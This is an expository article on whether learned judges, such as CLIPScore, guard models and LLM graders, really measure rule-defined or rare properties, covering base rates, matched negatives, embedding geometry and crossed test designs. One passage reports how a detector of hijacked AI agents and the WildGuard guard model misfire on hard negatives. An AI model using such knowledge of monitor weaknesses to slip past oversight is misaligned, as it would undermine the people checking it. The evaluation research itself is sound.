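# Do Learned Judges Measure Rule Violations and Rare Properties?

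## How a score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing

A learned judge is a trained model whose score or label is used to measure a property, such as whether a caption fits its picture or whether a message breaks a platform's rule against selling weapons. Online platforms use such judges to find forbidden content, and AI developers use them to grade the output of other models. These uses work only if the score depends on the property. But a score can also depend on a related concept that usually accompanies the property, such as the topic of a message or the typical look of a scene. The two go together on most test items, so a judge that responds only to the related concept can be right nearly every time.

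### The kinds of learned judge

An embedding judge turns an item and a description into two vectors (lists of numbers) and uses the similarity of the vectors as the score. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, gave image captioning an early judge of this kind. They started from CLIP, a model whose training on 400 million captioned web images pushed the vectors of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart. For an image vector v and a caption vector c, the score is

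CLIP-S(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and the factor 2.5 stretches the usual values over the range from 0 to 1. Earlier metrics needed captions written by people to compare against. This one needs none, and a single consumer graphics card scored about 4,000 pairs a minute.

A vision-language judge is a generative model that takes images or video and instructions, and writes a verdict. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on small grid-world games. The judge receives rendered frames of a game, the mission and the moves, and must state whether the player succeeded.

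Text judges do the same with written material. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, sketches a judge that grades whether an AI agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly in a customer-service conversation.

A guard model is a classifier that screens messages or model outputs for policy violations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers usually make one by labelling thousands of examples under the policy and training on the labels. The policy's text is never part of the classifier's input, so the classifier has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes both the written policy and the content as input, and reasons through the case before classifying it. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still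 classify content better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

One reason people use learned judges is that human labels are slow and expensive. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. They report that a multimodal language model cut labelling time about fifteenfold and cost more than tenfold compared with human review, at comparable quality. Pinterest went from running these studies infrequently to running them daily. Experts still label some content, because the model has to agree closely enough with their labels before a new metric goes live.

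The other reason is that many properties have no program that tests for them. Nobody can write a rule about the characters in a message that identifies exactly which messages are empathetic. In an example from Anthropic, a support agent must handle a refund. A model grades the agent's empathy, while ordinary code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than 100. Such code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it is brittle when a valid answer takes a form the programmer did not expect. When no such program exists or it is too brittle, people often use a learned judge instead, even for tasks that consist of applying a rule.

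### Appearance and rule

The look of a picture settles whether it is "a photo of a chessboard". Boards differ in colour and angle, but they resemble one another, and a model that has learned the resemblance has learned the property. Whether the picture shows "a legal chess position" depends on rules. Each side must have exactly one king, no pawn may stand on the first or last rank, and the player who has just moved may not have left their own king in check. If a white pawn moves from the seventh rank to the eighth and stays a pawn, the position becomes illegal, but the photograph hardly changes.

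Legality is a rule-defined property, meaning that it depends on whether an item meets a condition, regardless of how the item looks. The condition may be a count, an order, a threshold or a prohibition. A legal item can be nearly identical to an illegal one, and items with the same status may have nothing visible in common. Resemblance is the right thing to learn for an appearance-defined property, such as being a photo of a chessboard. For a rule-defined property, it is a substitute that works only as long as the violations happen to look different from everything else.

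### Two senses of "rare"

Judges measure the substitute partly because their training data contain so few examples of the property itself. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) attribute this scarcity to what people choose to write down. Someone who posts a picture from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people standing behind the field. The researchers searched LAION-2B, a web-scale collection of captioned images, for words that express counts, positions, time order and negation. They then read a sample of 100 matches of each kind to see how many described something visible in the image. They estimate that 1.7% of all captions in the collection describe counts, 0.2% time order, and 0.1% each position and negation. For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of captions.

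On tests of these four skills, open models scored on average 54 points below people. The models tested, including OpenCLIP and LLaVA-1.5, are from an earlier generation, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems. The explanation for the gap has better support. Larger models and more data of the same kind did not bring out the skills, but changing what annotators were asked to describe did. Given more demanding instructions for the same images, annotators mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often, and fine-tuning on these captions improved the models.

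A property can also be rare among the items that a judge has to score. Its base rate is the share of items in actual use that have it. When the base rate is low, false alarms can outnumber hits even for a judge that understands the property well, because so many items lack the property. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, shows how large this effect can be. If 2% of entries were faulty, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

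A property can be rare in a judge's training data but common in the items it judges, or the reverse. Photographs of exactly three people may be plentiful, for example, while captions that give the number are scarce. Spam can be abundant in a training set built for detecting it and scarce in a careful user's mail. The two problems also need different remedies. A judge that never learned a property needs examples where that property determines the right answer, or a different method. A judge that has learned the property but faces a low base rate of violations needs a lower false-alarm rate on compliant items, and even understanding the rule perfectly would not make violations more common.

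### What the error rates depend on

Suppose a judge scores each item for suspicion and flags those above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of real violations flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of compliant items flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces one. To compare judges without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a random violation gets a more suspicious score than a random compliant item, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

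The base rate enters into none of these quantities. The choice of compliant items does. Let a share w of the compliant items in a test be easy negatives, which have nothing to do with the subject of the rule, and let the remaining share, 1 − w, be matched negatives, which resemble the violations in everything but the property under test. (How to construct them is a craft of its own.) Then

false-positive rate = w × (rate on easy negatives) + (1 − w) × (rate on matched negatives)

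The AUROC is averaged in the same way, because a randomly drawn compliant item is easy with probability w and matched otherwise. Whoever builds the test also sets w, which determines much of the result.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a rule that personal data must be deleted within ninety days, and a company that kept some for four hundred days. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 short case descriptions against this rule, but detects only whether each case is about the retention of personal data.

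| Cases | Number | Flagged by the topic judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations (data kept for 400 days) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Off-topic (a dispute about parking) | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| On-topic but compliant (data deleted after 60 days) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 550 | 950 |

The judge scores 95%, with a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, because it ranks every violation above every off-topic case and ties it with every on-topic one. If we replace the 450 off-topic cases with on-topic, compliant ones, so that all 500 negatives are matched, the same judge flags all 1,000 cases and scores 50%, with an AUROC of 0.5. It had no information about the number of days in either test.

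A second judge does apply the ninety-day limit but errs at random on 5% of cases of every sort. Its expected accuracy on the original 1,000 cases is also 95% and its AUROC is also 0.95, so the original test gives no basis for choosing between the two judges. The second judge keeps both figures when the only negatives are matched ones.

Real detectors rarely respond to topic alone, as the topic judge does, but their false alarms also cluster among hard negatives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for a detector of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, the detector flagged 11.8% of benign runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. By the formula, its overall false-positive rate would be about 14% on a test with nine benign runs to each hard negative, and about 25% on a test with equal numbers.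 The detector's AUROC of 0.879 does not show this difference.

Guard models can do worse. Sadhu and colleagues found that WildGuard flagged 75% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest reviewed the false positives of the company's labelling model, they typically found borderline material. These errors are less serious than flagging clearly harmless content, which Pinterest finds somewhat reassuring, but borderline cases are also the only ones where a policy's exact wording affects the verdict.

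The same pattern appears in the older CLIPScore results. Hessel and colleagues gave the embedding judge an image and two captions written by people, one right and one wrong, and it scored the right one higher 99.3% of the time. On another collection, where the wrong caption was a correct one with a single noun phrase swapped (such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle"), it did so 87.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. The drop is in the expected direction, but the collections differ in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of making the wrong caption more similar to the right one. Even the harder test concerns which objects are in the picture, which is a matter of appearance.

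### Validity

The topic judge lacks what measurement theory calls validity. An instrument is reliable if it gives steady readings, and valid if those readings depend on the property it is supposed to measure. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is reliable but not valid. A valid judge's score should change when the property changes and stay the same when only related things change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures these two requirements separately. Invariance, S, is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict alone, such as a change of format. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that alters the correct verdict. Both measures are needed, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit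 has S = 0 and R = 1. Zhang and colleagues apply the same requirements to judges of images, whose verdicts should stay the same under a new rendering style and change when an intervention in the game turns success into failure. The topic judge meets only the invariance requirement. Its verdict on the case of the four hundred days correctly stays the same when the case is reworded, but it also stays the same when the four hundred becomes sixty, which should change it.

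Chen and colleagues measured invariance and sensitivity for seven text judges, mainly on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A typical edit that should change the verdict turns a finding about one river basin into a finding about all basins. Three human annotators decided which edits changed what a sentence claims. With thresholds set so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits, the average invariance was 0.945 and the average sensitivity was 0.319. The judges therefore missed about two in three of the changes that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.561.

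All seven judges come from their makers' smaller or cheaper model lines, so stronger models may do better. A judge may also detect a change that its grading scale is too coarse to express, in which case its true sensitivity would be higher than measured. Still, all seven would have passed a test of steadiness alone.

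## What embedding similarity can and cannot express

An embedding judge's score depends only on the angle between one vector for the image and one for the caption. The score can fail to reflect a rule because the geometry cannot represent it, or because training never led the model to encode it. Better training data would help only if the geometry can represent the rule.

### Contrastive training

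CLIP scales every vector to length 1. The cosine of the angle between an image vector v and a caption vector c is then the sum of the products of their coordinates:

cos(v, c) = v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + v_d c_d

The cosine of two embedding vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It sums contributions from every coordinate, so a mismatch in one can be offset by matches in others. Breaking a rule therefore lowers a caption's score only by as much as the coordinates that record the rule contribute, however important the rule is.

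Each training step takes a batch of B images with their captions (32,768 pairs for the original CLIP). An image encoder and a text encoder, both neural networks, turn them into vectors, and the program computes the cosine s_ij of every image i with every caption j. The loss for image i is

L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies differences between cosines. The loss is close to zero when the image's own caption scores well above the other captions in the batch. The same formula applies to each caption and the images competing for it, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce the total.

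The competing captions are roughly a random sample from the web, so the correct one is usually easy to pick out. Suppose an image shows an orange square and a blue triangle, and the encoders record only which shapes and colours are present. The image's own caption scores 0.3, and the other 32,767, about dogs and kitchens and football, score 0.1. With τ = 0.01 the loss is about 0.00007, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. If the batch also contained "a blue square and an orange triangle", that caption would score 0.3 too, and the loss would rise to log 2, or about 0.69. The loss penalises an encoder for ignoring which colour belongs to which shape only when the batch contains a caption of this kind, and a random batch hardly ever does.

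Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, argue that CLIP confuses such captions because attribute binding, the link between an attribute and its owner, makes no difference to the training objective. On their account, training therefore does not push the two encoders to record that link in compatible ways.

### The impossibility argument

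Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the trouble goes deeper than training, and that no arrangement of unit vectors could do what users want from CLIP. They imagine a small world of M distinct objects, no more than there are dimensions, and encoders that can place each image and text wherever they like. Write i(·) for the vector of an image and t(·) for the vector of a text. A good arrangement has to meet four conditions, which in slightly shortened form are:

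- **Content.** An image of objects x and y is closer to the name of either than to the name of an absent object z: i(x, y)·t(x) > i(x, y)·t(z). Two images of the same object with different attributes are closer to each other than to an image of another object.
- **Attribute binding.** An image of x with attribute a is closer to the word for a than an image of x with attribute b is. Two scenes with swapped attributes have different vectors: i(x_a, y_b)·i(x_b, y_a) < 1.
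- **Spatial relations.** Images of the same objects in different places or relations have different vectors, and images that share a relation are closer than images that do not.
- **Negation.** "Not x" is further from "x", and from images of x, than other texts are. "Not x" and "not y" are closer to each other than "x" and "y", because many images fit both negations.

According to the abstract, no space can meet any two of these conditions together. Even if every step holds, the proofs show only that the content condition is incompatible with each of the others. They do not cover pairs that leave out the content condition.

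The argument starts with an image of two objects. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector e that is closest to the two objects and furthest from all the rest, by maximising

e·i(x₁) + e·i(x₂) − Σ_{j≥3} e·i(x_j) = e·(2i(x₁) + 2i(x₂) − S)

where S is the sum of the vectors of all M objects. They take S to be about zero, on the ground that random directions in a high-dimensional space cancel out. The best e then points along i(x₁) + i(x₂), so the vector of a two-object image is the sum of the vectors of its objects, scaled back to length 1.

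An attribute enters as a small shift towards the word for it. The vector of a red car is (1 − δ)i(car) + p·t(red), where δ is small. If a car and a ball are equally close to the word "red", then p is the same for both, and the same holds for "black" with a shift q. A red car and a black ball together give, apart from scaling,

(1 − δ)[i(car) + i(ball)] + p·t(red) + q·t(black)

A black car and a red ball give the same four terms. The two scenes therefore share one vector, which contradicts the binding condition.

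The other proofs follow the same plan. For negation, the optimisation makes the vector for "not a chair" the exact opposite of the vector for "chair". Reversing two vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" end up as far apart as "chair" and "penguin", when they should be closer.

### Where the proof fails

The content condition requires a two-object image to be closer to its own objects than to others, and a region of vectors satisfies this inequality. The lemma replaces that region with the single vector that is best by one particular measure, and the contradiction depends on this replacement.

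A small construction shows that the conditions themselves are compatible. Give each object its own axis, at right angles to the others, and reserve one more axis, u, for binding. Place the two scenes at

red car, black ball: (car + ball + ½u) / 1.5
black car, red ball: (car + ball − ½u) / 1.5

Both images have a cosine of 0.67 with "car" and with "ball" and 0 with every other object, so the content condition holds. Their cosine with each other is 0.78, so the swapped scenes have different vectors. The single axis u works for every pair of objects if a plus sign marks the scenes in which the alphabetically first object has the alphabetically first attribute. Adding an axis for each attribute satisfies the remaining requirements on content and binding.

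The same kind of construction works for negation. We can represent "not a chair" as a shared "not" axis minus the chair axis, divided by √2. Its cosine is −0.71 with "chair", 0 with "penguin" and 0.5 with "not a penguin", and all three inequalities hold. The spatial proof needs one vector at an acute angle to each of two others. Two vectors 60 degrees from it, on either side, would satisfy this, but the optimisation forces those two to be exact opposites, and no vector can be at an acute angle to both.

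The claim that S is about zero is also doubtful. The average of many random directions tends to zero, but their sum does not. For 100 unit vectors at right angles, the sum has length 10, while the part that the lemma keeps, 2i(x₁) + 2i(x₂), has length 2.8. The sum does vanish if the vectors are spread perfectly evenly, as Kang and colleagues assume in their proof about negation, but they also cite evidence that real CLIP vectors are spread very unevenly. When they check the binding result by adding random noise to the attribute shifts, swapped scenes have a cosine of approximately 1, while the condition only requires a cosine below 1.

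Without the optimisation step, only a conditional result remains. If an encoder represents a scene by adding up its parts, and an attribute adds the same vector whichever object has it, then two scenes that differ only by swapping attributes between objects get the same vector, and no scoring method can tell them apart. One measurement suggests that CLIP adds parts in this way, at least roughly. In a sum of k perpendicular unit vectors, scaled to length 1, each part has a cosine of 1/√k with the whole, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues found a similar decline in CLIP. Images with more than six to eight labelled objects were about as close to those objects' names as random noise was.

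Negation also remains a problem for embedding similarity. Strictly, "no chair" is true of every image without a chair, so its vector should be close to images of penguins, lorries and soup. If the vectors of m such images are at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosines with any single unit vector add up to at most 1, so at least one of the cosines is no higher than 1/√m. For 100 images, that is 0.1. All of these images can still score well above an image of a chair, whose cosine with the caption can be strongly negative, but at least one of them must have a low score even though the caption is true of it.

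Kang and colleagues also tested existing encoders. NegCLIP is CLIP trained further on deliberately altered captions, and SigLIP is a 2023 encoder with a different contrastive loss. The last row of the table shows the remedy Kang and colleagues propose. It keeps a separate vector for each image patch and each caption token (a word or part of one), computes the cosine between every patch and every token, and passes the resulting grid to a small trained network.

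| Accuracy, % | Binding, rendered shapes | Binding, photographs | Spatial relations | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 20.2 | 61.8 | 30.5 | 41.5 |
| NegCLIP | 21.8 | 72.4 | 33.2 | 31.4 |
| SigLIP | 13.3 | 48.4 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| Grid of cosines on CLIP | 39.9 | 68.1 | 63.7 | 48.6 |

SigLIP does no better than the original CLIP on any of these tests, so the weakness is not limited to the oldest model, although the comparison includes no image encoder newer than SigLIP. The below-chance scores on rendered shapes should be read with caution, because Koishigarina and colleagues object to tests like this one, whose captions describe only one of the two objects. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong caption "yellow cube" mentions something from each object and may fit the whole picture better than the right caption,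 "yellow sphere". The grid's improvement on spatial relations is harder to dismiss. Because the grid uses CLIP's encoders unchanged, the encoders must capture a good deal of information about layout that the single cosine leaves out.

### Binding that the cosine misses

If two scenes that differ only by swapped colours shared a vector, nothing could recover from it which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this on rendered scenes of two objects, using CLEVR, which contains coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and PUG:SPARE, which contains coloured animals. They made PUG:SPARE because an animal's colour could be inferred from its position in an earlier set. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and the same caption with the colours swapped. Its accuracy was 0.56 on CLEVR and 0.50 on PUG:SPARE, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

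They then trained linear probes on the image vectors alone. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the coordinates for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum, while the encoder stays fixed. Each probe predicted which of eight colours one kind of object, such as the cube, had. The average accuracy on combinations of two coloured objects absent from the probes' training data was 0.96 on CLEVR and 0.95 on PUG:SPARE. Probes on the caption vectors scored 1.00 on both.

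The paper compares these figures with a random baseline of 0.12, which is too low. A probe given both colours in a CLEVR scene, but not which object had which, would be right about 56% of the time. It would always be right in the one scene in eight where the colours match, and right half the time in the rest. In a more informative control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to identify only which colours were present, then probed those. The probes scored 0.66 on images, 30 points below CLIP. They scored 0.85 on text, so the perfect score on captions is weaker evidence than it looks.

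Binding in the image vectors weakens in crowded scenes. Probe accuracy on CLEVR fell from about 0.9 with two objects to around 0.6 with many, though a single unusual object remained detectable at higher object counts. In images full of green spheres and red cubes, a linear classifier detected a single red sphere among them with accuracy above 0.80 for up to 35 objects. Cosine similarity between the same images and captions performed at chance.

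These findings show that the lemma's conclusion does not describe CLIP. They are also consistent with the failure on captions, as the construction with the axis u shows. Suppose images record binding along u, while captions record it along another axis, w, perpendicular to u. The image is (car + ball + ½u)/1.5, the correct caption is (car + ball + ½w)/1.5 and the swapped caption is (car + ball − ½w)/1.5. Both captions have a cosine of 0.89 with the image. A probe could read the binding from any of the three vectors, but the cosine between image and caption does not depend on it.

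If CLIP works like this, turning the caption vectors so that w lines up with u should fix the score. Koishigarina and colleagues replaced the cosine of v and c with the cosine of v and Ac, where A is a square matrix. They trained only A and included swapped captions among the competing captions.

| Test | Training data for the map | CLIP | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, correct or swapped caption | CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.95 |
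| PUG:SPARE, correct or swapped caption | PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Photographs, swapped attributes | COCO captions | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, fluent swapped captions | COCO captions | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Spatial relations (What'sUp) | COCO captions | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Spatial relations (What'sUp) | Spatial captions | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Naming the object (ImageNet) | COCO captions | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The gains are large on rendered scenes and modest on photographs. Training the map to match attributes did not improve its handling of spatial relations. That improved only when the map was trained on half of the spatial test's data and tested on the other half. The map also made CLIP worse at naming single objects. Each kind of rule seems to need its own training examples, and correcting for one can make the score less accurate for something else.

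Kang and colleagues concluded that no learned scorer applied to the finished vectors could help, and the one they tried scored 25.4% on What'sUp, which is near chance. But they trained it on synthetic scenes and tested it on a different collection, so it may have failed because its training didn't transfer rather than because the vectors lacked the information.

One detail of the linear-map experiments supports the explanation from random captions. On CLEVR, the map reached 0.95 even without deliberately swapped captions in training. CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two coloured objects, so an ordinary batch will often contain the swapped caption by accident. COCO captions are far more varied. On COCO, the map picked the original caption over shuffled versions of it only 32% of the time when trained without altered captions, and 81% of the time when trained with them. CLIP without a map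 did so 48% of the time.

The recovery depended on which pairings of colour and shape appeared in training, and this matters for rare properties. In the experiments above, the training data for the probes and the map included every pairing, though not every combination of two such objects. The map scored 1.29% on another version of the task, where training left out some pairings, such as a brown cube. It scored 94.3% on the same data when training included every pairing. All these experiments used OpenAI's CLIP models, so they do not establish how much binding the vectors of SigLIP or later encoders contain.

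### How many rules one vector can serve

One spare dimension is enough for one kind of binding, but a judge that has to work for any rule needs enough dimensions for all of them. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) calculates a minimum number. The paper studies search, in which a system ranks stored documents by their cosine with a query. For an embedding judge, the items replace the documents and the description of the property replaces the query, so each rule corresponds to a set of items that should score highest.

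Take n documents, and suppose that for every possible set of k of them there is a query on which each member of the set scores at least 2γ higher than every other document. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of size k. The proof counts how many queries fit into the space. Any two of the sets differ, so each contains a document that the other lacks, and the required margin then forces their queries to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and all of them lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them can fit.

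With γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for retrieving any two documents out of a million, and 3,296 for any 1,000 out of a million. For rules that each pick out half of a collection of 10,000 items, it gives about 2,900. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and most of those in web search have fewer than 1,000. The true requirement is higher than the formula's minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, without having to model language, they needed more than 18 dimensions to retrieve every pair out of 100 documents, while the formula gives 4.

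This proof uses inequalities throughout, unlike the argument of Kang and colleagues, but its conclusion is about serving every set at once. It therefore gives no reason to expect a judge to miss any particular rule, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which sets an encoder will fail on. The bound also does not cover a judge that is allowed to make a few mistakes.

They also built a test, LIMIT, from short texts listing what each person likes, with queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two correct documents. The embedding models tested came from the leading families of 2025, including Gemini Embeddings and Qwen 3 Embeddings. These are much newer than CLIP, but the test covers only text. With 50,000 documents, the models struggled to place even 20% of the correct ones in their top 100. With only 46 documents, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the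 correct ones in its top two.

The bound cannot explain the failure on 46 documents, because Weller and colleagues fitted that version perfectly in 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, and the models have at least 1,024. Unfamiliar subject matter doesn't explain it either, since one model trained on similar examples still found only 2.8% of the correct documents in its top ten. As with binding, the embeddings had enough dimensions to represent the answer, but training did not produce embeddings that did.

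Two other methods did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generative model that read all 46 documents together with the queries, answered all 1,000 correctly. BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, scored almost perfectly on the full collection. But on the small version, it lost almost 90% of its score when synonyms replaced the original words, and fell below most of the embedding models.

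### Logical words and rare names

Some rules depend on a single small word. In *Logic Unseen*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues changed one element at a time in accurate image captions and recorded the CLIP score (here the cosine times 100). In a caption about a man holding "a spatula and a pan", replacing the spatula with a book lowered the score by 4.04 points, while replacing "and" with "or" raised it by 0.46. In a caption about running children, changing "including the boy on the left" to "except the boy on the left" raised the score by 0.85, even though it reversed the caption's claim about him.

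These are hand-picked examples, and the one with "or" is weaker than it seems, because a man who holds both things does hold one or the other. Zhou and colleagues followed them up with a benchmark of 51,360 pairs in nine categories, including negation, condition and causality. The models they tested scored more than 40 points below people. They attribute this both to the scarcity of logical relations in training data and to a training objective that does not account for them. As a remedy, they train on captions with one altered element, as the linear map does, and report substantial gains.

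Names that are rare in training data cause a different failure, which affects even purely visual properties. In *MV-RAG*, Dayani, Benishu and Benaim (2025) built a system that generates several views of an object from a text prompt, and wanted to know whether its pictures matched rare prompts. They compared photographs with both the specific name and the general class.

| Photographs of | Similarity to specific name | Similarity to general class |
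|---|---|---|
| Airedale Terrier | 89.54 | 64.23 |
| American Hairless Terrier | 83.08 | 64.59 |
| Bucovina Shepherd Dog | 63.59 | 63.41 |
| BMW 319 (a car) | 66.33 | 65.14 |

For the two terriers, the specific name adds about 20 points or more. For the Bucovina Shepherd Dog it adds 0.18, so CLIP's score is almost the same as its score for "dog". Four examples are too few to show how common this is, but a retrieval test on a larger set of rare concepts gives similar evidence. Dayani and colleagues mixed pictures of 196 mostly rare objects with ordinary photographs and searched for each object by name. On average, 46% of the five pictures that CLIP ranked highest were wrong. They also show cases where a generated picture of the wrong thing scored higher than a real photograph of the right one.

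SigLIP did better than CLIP in the same test, with only 21% of its top five results wrong, although it did poorly on swapped attributes. It also compresses each picture into one vector, so that geometry cannot explain CLIP's higher error rate. BM25, which matches the name against a written caption without using the picture, got 15% wrong.

Dayani and colleagues eventually stopped measuring similarity between text and image, and instead compared the generated pictures with real photographs of the same object. That works for a dog breed, but it would not work for a property defined by rules, such as the legality of a chess position, because an illegal position can closely resemble a legal one.

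## How controlled negatives are built and what they rule out

If a judge can reliably tell legal chess positions from illegal ones that look almost the same, it can't be relying on the general look of the board. The legal positions are called controlled negatives, or matched negatives. When the judge also receives the rule as text, testers can vary the rule as well as the item. There are four main designs, and later ones rule out explanations that earlier ones leave open.

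### Changing the rule or the item

The simplest design removes or changes the rule. Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from each case, shuffled it, or replaced it with a rule from another field of regulation, then measured whether detectors became less accurate. They call it rule blindness when a verdict stays the same even though the rule that should decide it has been removed or changed.

Accuracy can stay the same after the rule is deleted, though, either because the detector doesn't use the rule or because the items reveal the answer without it. For example, a company that concealed a data breach for a year has probably broken whatever rule applies, so a competent lawyer would also do well on such cases without seeing the rule. A changed verdict is also hard to interpret, because without the rule there is no correct answer to compare it with.

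Another design changes one decisive feature of the item. For a rule that limits how long personal data can be kept to ninety days, "four hundred days" might become "sixty days". A judge that responds only to the topic fails this test, because the topic stays the same. But a judge can pass without using the rule if it learned in training that four hundred days is a long time to keep personal data. It would still flag the four-hundred-day case under a rule that allowed five hundred days. The design therefore rules out reliance on the topic alone, but not reliance on a memorised standard.

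To rule out the possibility that a judge is applying a memorised standard, the tester can hold the item fixed and reverse the rule. Sadhu and colleagues built 208 pairs in which the same scenario, character for character, appears once with a rule that permits the conduct and once with a rule that prohibits it. A judge that reads only the scenario has to give both the same verdict. However, the rule alone now determines the answer, because every strict rule is paired with a violation and every lenient one with compliance. The researchers matched the rules in length and tried to remove telltale wording, yet a baseline that used only simple cues in the rule reached an AUROC of 0.71. A small neural network trained on such pairs reached 0.887, but this design cannot show whether it compared the rule with the scenario or learned to recognise strict rules.

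### The crossed design

Pairing each of two rules with each of two items solves both problems. In one set from the benchmark that Sadhu and colleagues built for this purpose, the rules govern when a bank may apply simplified checks to a dormant account, and both items concern an account holding $2,500.

| | Item A: a retail account | Item B: an institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 0: retail below $1,000, institutional below $5,000 | violation | compliant |
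| Rule 1: retail below $5,000, institutional below $1,000 | compliant | violation |

To get all four cells right, a judge has to find the type of account in the item, look up that type's limit in the rule, and compare it with the balance. The benchmark contains 200 such sets, 25 in each of eight fields of regulation. A program computes the correct verdicts from the numbers. In each set, a coin toss decided which assignment of the limits became rule 0, so that the rule writers' habits could not create a pattern.

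A judge that reads only the item gives A the same verdict under both rules, and does the same for B. Each verdict is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so the judge gets exactly two of the four cells right. A judge that reads only the rule also gets exactly two right, because it gives both items the same verdict under each rule, and that verdict is right for only one of them.

A judge might use both inputs but weigh them separately, for instance by adding some suspicion for a strict-sounding rule and some more for a large balance. Its score then has the form f(rule) + g(item), and it flags a case when the score exceeds a threshold t. To get all four cells right it would need

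f(0) + g(A) > t  
f(1) + g(B) > t  
f(0) + g(B) ≤ t  
f(1) + g(A) ≤ t

Adding the first two inequalities gives f(0) + f(1) + g(A) + g(B) > 2t. Adding the last two gives f(0) + f(1) + g(A) + g(B) ≤ 2t. These contradict each other, so no score of this form gets all four cases right, even if f and g are large neural networks. It can get three right, for example by flagging only rule 0 with item A, but its ranking of the four cases is still no better than chance. Without ties, either the violations have the highest and lowest scores and the compliant cases lie between them, or the reverse. The AUROC within the set is 0.5 either way, and ties don't change it.

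Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such models additive and give a way to look for them using data that wasn't built by crossing texts with images. They score every text in a test set with every image, including the mismatched ones. They then replace the score of each real pair with the average for its text, plus the average for its image, minus the overall average. The result is the closest additive approximation to the model. If it is as accurate as the model, any interactions the model computes between text and image aren't improving its accuracy.

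They first tested this on data where they knew the answer. On artificial data whose labels depend only on how the two inputs combine, a neural network was 99.0% accurate and its additive version was 53.8% accurate, close to chance. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images, balanced to require both inputs, the additive version lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. They also tested seven classification tasks without such balancing. Accuracy hardly fell on many of these, even though the models could combine text and image.

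In a crossed set, the part of the scores s that the additive version leaves out depends on one number:

D = s(0, A) + s(1, B) − s(0, B) − s(1, A)

D is zero for every additive judge. A positive D means the score contains some information about which rule goes with which item, but the verdicts can still be wrong.

### Why the cases must be scored together

A judge that always answers "violation" gets a perfect score on a test that contains only violations. On a crossed set, it gets half the cells right, as do several other judges that never apply the rule. Differences between these judges appear when a judge earns credit only for getting all the cells in a related group right.

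| Judge | Cells right | Both right: same item, two rules | Both right: same rule, two items | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "violation" | 2 of 4 | never | never | never |
| Reads only the item | 2 of 4 | never | at most half the time | never |
| Reads only the rule | 2 of 4 | at most half the time | never | never |
| Additive, at its best | 3 of 4 | half the time | half the time | never |
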